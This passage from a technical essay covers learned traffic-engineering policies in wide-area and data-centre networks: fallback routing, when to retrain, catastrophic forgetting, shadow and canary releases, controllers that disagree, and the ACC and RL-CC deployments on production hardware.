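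Better link weights can supply part of this capacity at no cost. If both paths in the example have equal weights, the fallback splits the 12 Gb/s evenly and loses nothing. The weights have little effect while the controller's routes are in place, so the operator can choose them mainly for the fallback. In a large network, no set of weights will match the controller, but the operator can run an offline search for hours to find the set that minimizes the loss of important traffic.

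The operator also has to check the weights regularly. A simulator can remove all the controller's routes, apply the latest traffic matrix and list every link that would overload. This test would probably have exposed the two wrong weights in SWAN if Microsoft had run it before the outage with the weights the routers were actually using. Microsoft already uses the simulator from the BLASTSHIELD study for capacity planning and safety checks.

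Simulation can't find every fault, so a fallback needs drills on the live network. Google regularly rehearses disasters, and one lesson Jain and colleagues drew from the B4 outage was to test rare operations under stress. An operator can limit the risk by withdrawing one slice's routes at a quiet hour. If demand in the two-path example is then 8 Gb/s, the short path will be 80% full and the drill will succeed. If demand is 50% higher at the peak, it will reach 12 Gb/s and load the path to 120%. The operator should therefore scale the measured loads up to peak demand before calling the drill a success. A drill should also include the return to the controller's routes, since the bug that prolonged the SWAN outage was in the recovery.

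When there is time, the switch should be gradual. Suppose the controller moves x from 0.5 towards 1 in steps of 0.1 and checks the load after each step. At x = 0.8, the short path carries 9.6 Gb/s, and the next step would overload it. The controller can stop there and leave 2.4 Gb/s on the long path. A gradual switch is too slow if the current routes are losing most of the traffic, and it requires a controller that can still program routes. On a large network, operators can also switch one slice or plane at a time.

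A limit on sudden changes would also help prevent accidental fallbacks. After several commands meant for a few devices reached hundreds, Google began to require two separate lists for any large change, one of devices to take out of service and one of devices to leave alone. The software rejects the change if the lists conflict. A similar rule could have stopped SWAN's controller from removing every route because of one failed web request.

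Finally, the routers need rules for which traffic to drop first. If half of the 12 Gb/s is customer traffic, as on Microsoft's WAN, strict priorities let the short path carry all 6 Gb/s of it and 4 Gb/s of the rest. Priorities help only while the important traffic fits on every link. In Microsoft's simulation of a network-wide fallback, 9.5% of customer traffic was lost even though the routers dropped other traffic first.

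Traffic priorities also have to stay fixed during the emergency. When total demand is 16 Gb/s, including 8 Gb/s from customers, the short path's 10 Gb/s of capacity can still carry all the customer traffic. If programs then move 4 Gb/s of other traffic into the customer class, as some did during the SWAN outage, that class grows to 12 Gb/s and customers lose a sixth of their traffic.

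## Retraining and releasing a new policy

Falling back to another routing method gives engineers time, but the policy will fail again on the same traffic unless they change it, usually by retraining it. A retrained policy has never controlled the network, so it may fix one fault and introduce another.

### When to retrain

The simplest option is to retrain on a fixed schedule, such as the monthly one DOTE suggests. This works well when traffic changes gradually. In the two-path example, if other traffic on the long path grows by 0.5 Gb/s a month, monthly retraining keeps the MLU within 0.025 of the lowest possible. But if traffic changes abruptly the day after retraining, the policy stays out of date for a month.

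More frequent retraining shortens that delay but has risks. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025), a study of software that identifies types of network traffic, advises against periodic retraining where operators can avoid it, because retraining uses a lot of computing and can fit the model to short-lived details when little has changed.

A short training window can also give a temporary event too much weight. Suppose a backup adds 6 Gb/s to the long path for a week, and the policy has to use one x for all conditions. If training covers the last 30 days, the backup runs on less than a quarter of them and training keeps x = 0.5. If it covers the last ten days, the backup runs on 70% of them and training selects x = 0.75. Once the backup ends, the MLU is 0.9, compared with 0.6 at x = 0.5. A rise in demand to 14 Gb/s would then overload the short path, although an even split would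 leave both paths 70% full. The drift tests by Yuan and colleagues also showed that the most recent data are not always the best to train on.

Operators can instead retrain when a monitor detects drift. *ADORN* (2026), a study of mobile networks, trains an agent to decide when retraining is worth the resources it uses. The agent kept the average prediction error at 17% to 18%, below the chosen drift threshold. A baseline that always retrained did so eight times per episode, and many of those rounds were redundant.

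*Towards a Robust Transport Network With Self-adaptive Network Digital Twin* (2025) describes how a system updates a model that predicts network performance. After an alarm, the system starts retraining the model on data it already holds and ignores further alarms until training ends. It then archives the old weights and installs the new ones. A routing policy would need tests before installation because it controls traffic rather than only predicting performance. It would also have little data from the new regime at first. An hour after a change of regime, the records contain 12 new traffic matrices and about 8,600 from the previous month. Training on all of them hardly changes the policy, while training on only the newest 12 fits it to a single hour.

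A model with fixed inputs and outputs must be retrained when the topology changes. Liu and colleagues point out in their work on Geminet that the operator then has to use a slower solver until retraining ends. If a network had 30 topologies in three weeks and each retraining took six hours, it would have no usable learned policy for about a third of the time. A model that accepts changing topologies avoids this interruption. When retraining is necessary, the old traffic matrices remain useful because the training program can calculate how that traffic would load the new links.

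### How retraining can erase rare regimes

Retraining can damage what the policy already does well. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) defines catastrophic forgetting as the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier learning rapidly and drastically when they learn something new. It happens because the policy uses the same weights for all traffic conditions. An update that improves routing for this month's traffic also changes the routing for a holiday peak, and if the training data contain no holiday traffic matrices, the training loss does not measure the damage. The same neural network can learn both tasks when training alternates between them, so the cause is not a lack of capacity.

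The remedy for a policy that trains on recorded matrices is therefore to keep the old records and mix them with the new ones. Reinforcement learning on a live system is harder, because the data arrive in order and one regime may last for weeks. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found forgetting in all three types of agent it tested on cyber-physical systems (physical equipment under software control). Replaying old experience showed promise in reducing it.

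Hamadanian and colleagues used their simulated server system to test how much old experience to replay. A small store of recent experience lost the samples from earlier workloads. A large store kept them, but when a new workload appeared late in training, it made up too small a share of the samples for the policy to learn it well. Drawing equally from a small store and a large one solved that problem, but the policy then did poorly on a rare workload that returned after a long absence. Keeping a separate store for each workload preserved experience of the rare workload but worked less well for a new workload.

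Training a separate policy for each workload was more reliable than any of these. This would be difficult for the rarest routing regimes, because a four-hour event that happens once a year provides only 48 matrices. An operator can at least keep those 48 matrices permanently and reject any new policy that does worse on them than the old one.

### What the logs leave out

The policy that was routing traffic when the data was recorded has little effect on training a new policy that aims at a low MLU, because the training program can calculate the load under any shares. The exception is periods of packet loss, when the recorded traffic matrix understates demand.

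Policies that learn from measured delay or loss depend much more on past routing, because the logs cover only the splits that the old policy used. A model trained on these logs will still estimate delay or loss for any other split, but the logs contain no measurements of that split to correct the estimate.

Logs can also mislead about routes the old policy did use. Suppose it chose x = 0.8 at night, when demand was 8 Gb/s, and x = 0.5 at the evening peak, when demand was 16 Gb/s. The MLU was 0.64 at night and 0.8 in the evening, so x = 0.8 looks like the better split. A new policy that did not receive demand as an input might learn to use x = 0.8 all day, which would put 12.8 Gb/s on the short path at the peak.

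Reweighting the logged data can correct for how often a policy chose each action, provided it chose at random with known probabilities. If it chose x = 0.8 in 2% of intervals, regardless of demand, each of those intervals gets a weight of 50. The correction is impossible if the policy never chose x = 0.8, because the log has no such intervals to reweight.

A fallback takes over when traffic is hardest to route, so the logs from those periods record the fallback's performance rather than the learned policy's. If engineers leave these periods out, the new policy trains only on easier traffic, but if they include them without a label, the training program may attribute the fallback's results to the policy. A safety filter also narrows the data. The logs contain no traffic splits beyond its limit, so engineers cannot use them to justify loosening it later.

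The controller should record the routing the policy proposed, the routing that took effect, and the component that chose it. Hamadanian and colleagues gave their server policy an input that showed whether the safeguard was active. In a second study, on video streaming, they used the known behaviour of the playback buffer to calculate what would have happened after a risky choice, and trained the policy on those results. In routing, the same approach would work mainly for link loads.

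### Recorded traffic, then shadow running

Engineers can start a release by running the old and new versions on the same recorded traffic. The test set should include rare events, failed links and the worst traffic matrices from earlier searches. The engineers should compare the versions interval by interval, because a new version that lowers the average MLU from 0.62 to 0.60 may still raise the MLU from 0.95 to 1.05 at ten evening peaks. They cannot tell from recorded traffic how senders would react to the new routes, or whether the policy would compute them in time.

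The new version can then run in shadow on live measurements, which exposes missing inputs, crashes and slow computation. But because it doesn't control traffic in shadow, this test doesn't show how it would respond to congestion caused by its own decisions, including queues, lost packets and senders that slow down.

Shadow running can therefore miss oscillation. For example, the controller described earlier with k = 1 corrects the whole measured imbalance at each step. If the live policy keeps x at 0.5, the shadow controller measures no imbalance and proposes no change, so it looks stable. Once it is in control and acting on delayed measurements, a single disturbance can start the swings described earlier.

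### Why a small trial can mislead

In the next stage, the new version controls a small part of the network, such as one slice or a few per cent of the traffic. This limits the damage from a fault, but the results may not predict what happens when all traffic uses the new version.

Suppose the old policy uses x = 0.75, so at 12 Gb/s the short path carries 9 Gb/s and the long path 3 Gb/s. The new version controls 5% of the traffic and sends all of it over the long path. The long path is then about 35% full and the short path about 86% full, so the trial traffic has less delay than the rest, which makes the new version look better. If the new version controlled all the traffic, it would send 12 Gb/s over the long path and overload it.

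Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, measured this effect in a laboratory and at Netflix. In the laboratory, ten applications shared a link, and some used two connections instead of one. Those with two connections always had twice the throughput of the others. When all ten used two, none gained throughput, and the share of data that senders had to retransmit tripled.

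The Netflix experiment tested a cap on video quality that the company had introduced to relieve congestion. It used two similar 100 Gb/s links to the same internet provider, both congested every evening. For five days Netflix capped 95% of video sessions on one link and 5% on the other, about 14 million sessions in all. Within each link, capped sessions had about 5% lower throughput than uncapped ones, so an ordinary trial would have suggested that the cap made congestion worse. Comparing the two links showed that the cap raised throughput by 12%. An ordinary trial would not have shown this gain because uncapped sessions also used the capacity that capped sessions freed on the same link.

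Both experiments changed how much traffic senders put on a link, not which path it took, but a routing trial has the same problem whenever the old and new versions share links. Spang and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to extend a release in steps and measure at each step how it affects the traffic still on the old version. The other is a switchback experiment, in which all the traffic in a small area alternates between the two versions. A switchback is more accurate but exposes all of that area's traffic to the new version.

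Like a small test set, a short trial can miss rare conditions. If dangerous intervals occur independently at the earlier rate of one in 10,000, a one-week trial has an 82% chance of including none.

### Controllers that disagree

During a release, two versions control different parts of the same network, and each may assume routes that the other does not use. Slice controllers already have this problem. Suppose sites C and D belong to different slices and each sends 6 Gb/s to site B over the same two paths. C's controller plans to put C's traffic on the short path and D's on the long one, and D's controller plans the reverse. Either plan gives an MLU of 0.6 if both sites follow it. But each controller programs only its own site, so both sites use the short path, which receives 12 Gb/s.

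Devraj and colleagues measured such disagreements on a large commercial cloud WAN. In more than 10% of time windows, the bandwidth that two controllers assigned to the same path differed by over 10%, and in extreme cases by almost 80%. They found that the resulting congestion can load links 30% above capacity.

The controllers ran the same kind of optimisation and differed mainly in their demand estimates. Small differences in the estimates can change the routing a lot because a linear program may have many equally good solutions. If the goal in the two-path example is to deliver as much traffic as possible, every x from one sixth to five sixths delivers all 12 Gb/s. The solver might return x = 0.2 for an estimate of 12 Gb/s and x = 0.8 for 12.1 Gb/s.

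SYMPHONY, their method, adds a quadratic penalty to the objective:

minimise (undelivered demand) + λ · Σ u(e)²

where u(e) is the utilisation of link e and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At 12 Gb/s the sum is 0.72 for x = 0.5 and 1.04 for x = 5/6, so the solver now prefers an even split, and it makes the same choice at 12.1 Gb/s. Squaring is essential. Without it, the sum would be 1.2 for every x and the tie would remain.

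Devraj and colleagues simulated SYMPHONY on a provider's network, using 1,000 traffic matrices from six months of its high-priority traffic, and on three other networks. To imitate disagreeing controllers, they altered each slice's matrix by amounts measured on a production WAN. On average, SYMPHONY sent no traffic beyond link capacity. In the worst case, it sent 14 times less excess traffic than Microsoft's BLASTSHIELD. On the provider's network, it still delivered at least 99.5% as much traffic as a controller with perfect information.

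The 14-fold reduction does not measure the penalty alone, because the two systems also forward traffic differently. SYMPHONY's controllers fix the whole path at the source, while under BLASTSHIELD each slice chooses its own part of the path. Comparing SYMPHONY with an ordinary linear program that also fixes paths at the source better isolates the penalty's effect. In that comparison, SYMPHONY reduced the worst excess load on a link by 79%.

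Devraj and colleagues also prove that small changes in demand cause only limited changes in routing. The proof requires that no two sets of path loads produce the same link loads, which is impossible when there are more paths than links. A network of 50 nodes with four paths per pair has about 9,800 paths, and theirs had only about 400 links. They describe an extra term that would fix this, but left it out of their tests because they considered it unnecessary. The example of sites C and D shows why the requirement matters. Both plans load each path to 60%, so the penalty is the same for both and cannot make the controllers agree. The simulations are therefore better evidence for SYMPHONY than the proof.

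These results suggest that two versions of a learned policy could overload links even if each works well alone. One version might follow the first plan for C and D while the other follows the second. The disagreement could be larger than in the measurements, because two versions can choose different routes even when their inputs are identical. It need not be severe, since the separate DOTE models that Devraj and colleagues trained for each slice roughly matched SYMPHONY on ordinary traffic when the goal was a low MLU. Unlike an old and a new version, though, those models had all trained on data from the same period.

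An operator can check for this before the release by simulating the link loads on recorded traffic for each mixture of old and new policies. Ten slices released in a fixed order produce only nine such mixtures.

### Extending the release and going back

A gradual release limits how much traffic a faulty version can harm, but it keeps both versions active for longer. If engineers wait a week between slices, a network of ten slices runs mixed versions for nine weeks, during which traffic and topology may change. Releasing the largest slices together shortens that period but puts more traffic at risk at once.

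Engineers can also expand a policy's control in order of risk instead of area by area. In their video-streaming study, Hamadanian and colleagues first let the policy decide only where a mistake could not spoil the video, and used a conventional rule for the other choices. They gave the policy riskier decisions as training progressed. A routing policy could similarly start with quiet hours and take over the evening peak last, although success in quiet hours would be weak evidence that it could handle the peak.

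Even with the old version's weights archived, the operator still needs a conventional fallback, because the old model may no longer fit the network if the topology has changed since the release. Going back to the old version also moves traffic. If the new version uses x = 0.8 and the old one x = 0.5, going back shifts 3.6 Gb/s to the long path, which may by then carry other traffic. The controller should calculate the resulting loads before switching, and engineers should decide before the release which measurements will trigger a switch back.

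### ACC: learning on production switches

Two related network tasks provide evidence from real equipment, though neither is routing. *ACC* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a Huawei system that controls congestion marking and had run in production data centres for a year. When a switch's queue passes a threshold, the switch marks packets, and the marks make senders slow down. A low threshold keeps queues short but can leave capacity unused, while a high one does the opposite.

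Each switch has its own agent, which receives the queue length, output rate, rate of marked packets and current setting from the last three intervals. The agent chooses two thresholds and a marking probability from a fixed list. The reward combines link utilisation with a score for short queues. Yan and colleagues first trained the model offline on generated and recorded traffic, then let every switch continue learning from live traffic, exploring at an exponentially decreasing rate.

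ACC's design limits the harm from a bad choice in several ways. The agent can select only listed settings, and it acts about ten times more slowly than the senders react, to avoid disturbing them. ACC also keeps priority flow control, a separate mechanism that Yan and colleagues call the "last guard". If queues still grow too long, it pauses the senders before the switch has to drop packets.

With ACC, storage systems in one production data centre of about 300 machines completed about 20% more operations per second than under the fixed settings that equipment vendors had recommended. ACC may not account for all of the gain, because the comparison was between periods before and after the change, and the data centre had also received its machines and applications in stages. The account of the deployment gives no count of incidents or of returns to the fixed settings.

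Yan and colleagues separately tested how ACC handled unfamiliar traffic, using a version without offline training. When the traffic changed abruptly, transfers took longer for about a second, and then ACC did better than the fixed settings. It also did well when the traffic later switched back and forth between the two kinds, so it had not forgotten either, although this alternation took place within seconds.

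ACC shows that operators can let a policy learn on a production network when mistakes are small and feedback is fast. A bad ACC setting does not change any routes. At the 500-microsecond interval Yan and colleagues use to estimate how much computing ACC needs, an agent makes 600,000 decisions in the five minutes between two decisions of a typical TE controller.

### RL-CC: from a simulator to network cards

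RL-CC is a learned policy that sets each connection's sending rate. Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs*, trained it entirely in simulation. The policy takes its connection's delay as input and multiplies the sending rate by a factor. Its weights stay fixed after deployment, so it never explores on the real network.

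The neural network was too slow for the network cards, which had to make each decision within about 2 microseconds. The original network took 450 microseconds even after simplification, and a smaller one took 17. Fuhrer and colleagues recorded the smaller network's inputs and outputs and trained a set of decision trees to imitate it. The set had at most ten trees, each no more than four levels deep, and took 0.9 microseconds per decision.

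In a simulator that gave both models the same decision time, the trees and the smaller neural network performed almost identically, so both would have passed an offline test that ignored computing time. But on seven real network cards with 64 connections, the trees delivered useful data at 86% of the link's capacity and lost fewer than two packets per connection, while the smaller neural network reached only 31% and lost about 60,000.

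Fuhrer and colleagues then tested the trees on a live cluster of 64 machines. With 4,096 connections sending to one receiver, RL-CC lost 2.8 packets per connection, compared with 9.1 for Swift and 25.7 for DCQCN, two conventional methods. DCQCN delivered slightly more data in this kind of test but had much longer delays. RL-CC did worse with very small messages because it slowed down unnecessarily. The researchers had to write their own version of Swift, so the comparison with it is less certain.

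The tests ran on a real cluster, but the traffic came from standard benchmarks rather than customers, and the main tests lasted 60 seconds each. They show that a policy trained in simulation can work on production hardware, but they didn't cover drift over weeks or replacing one version with another.
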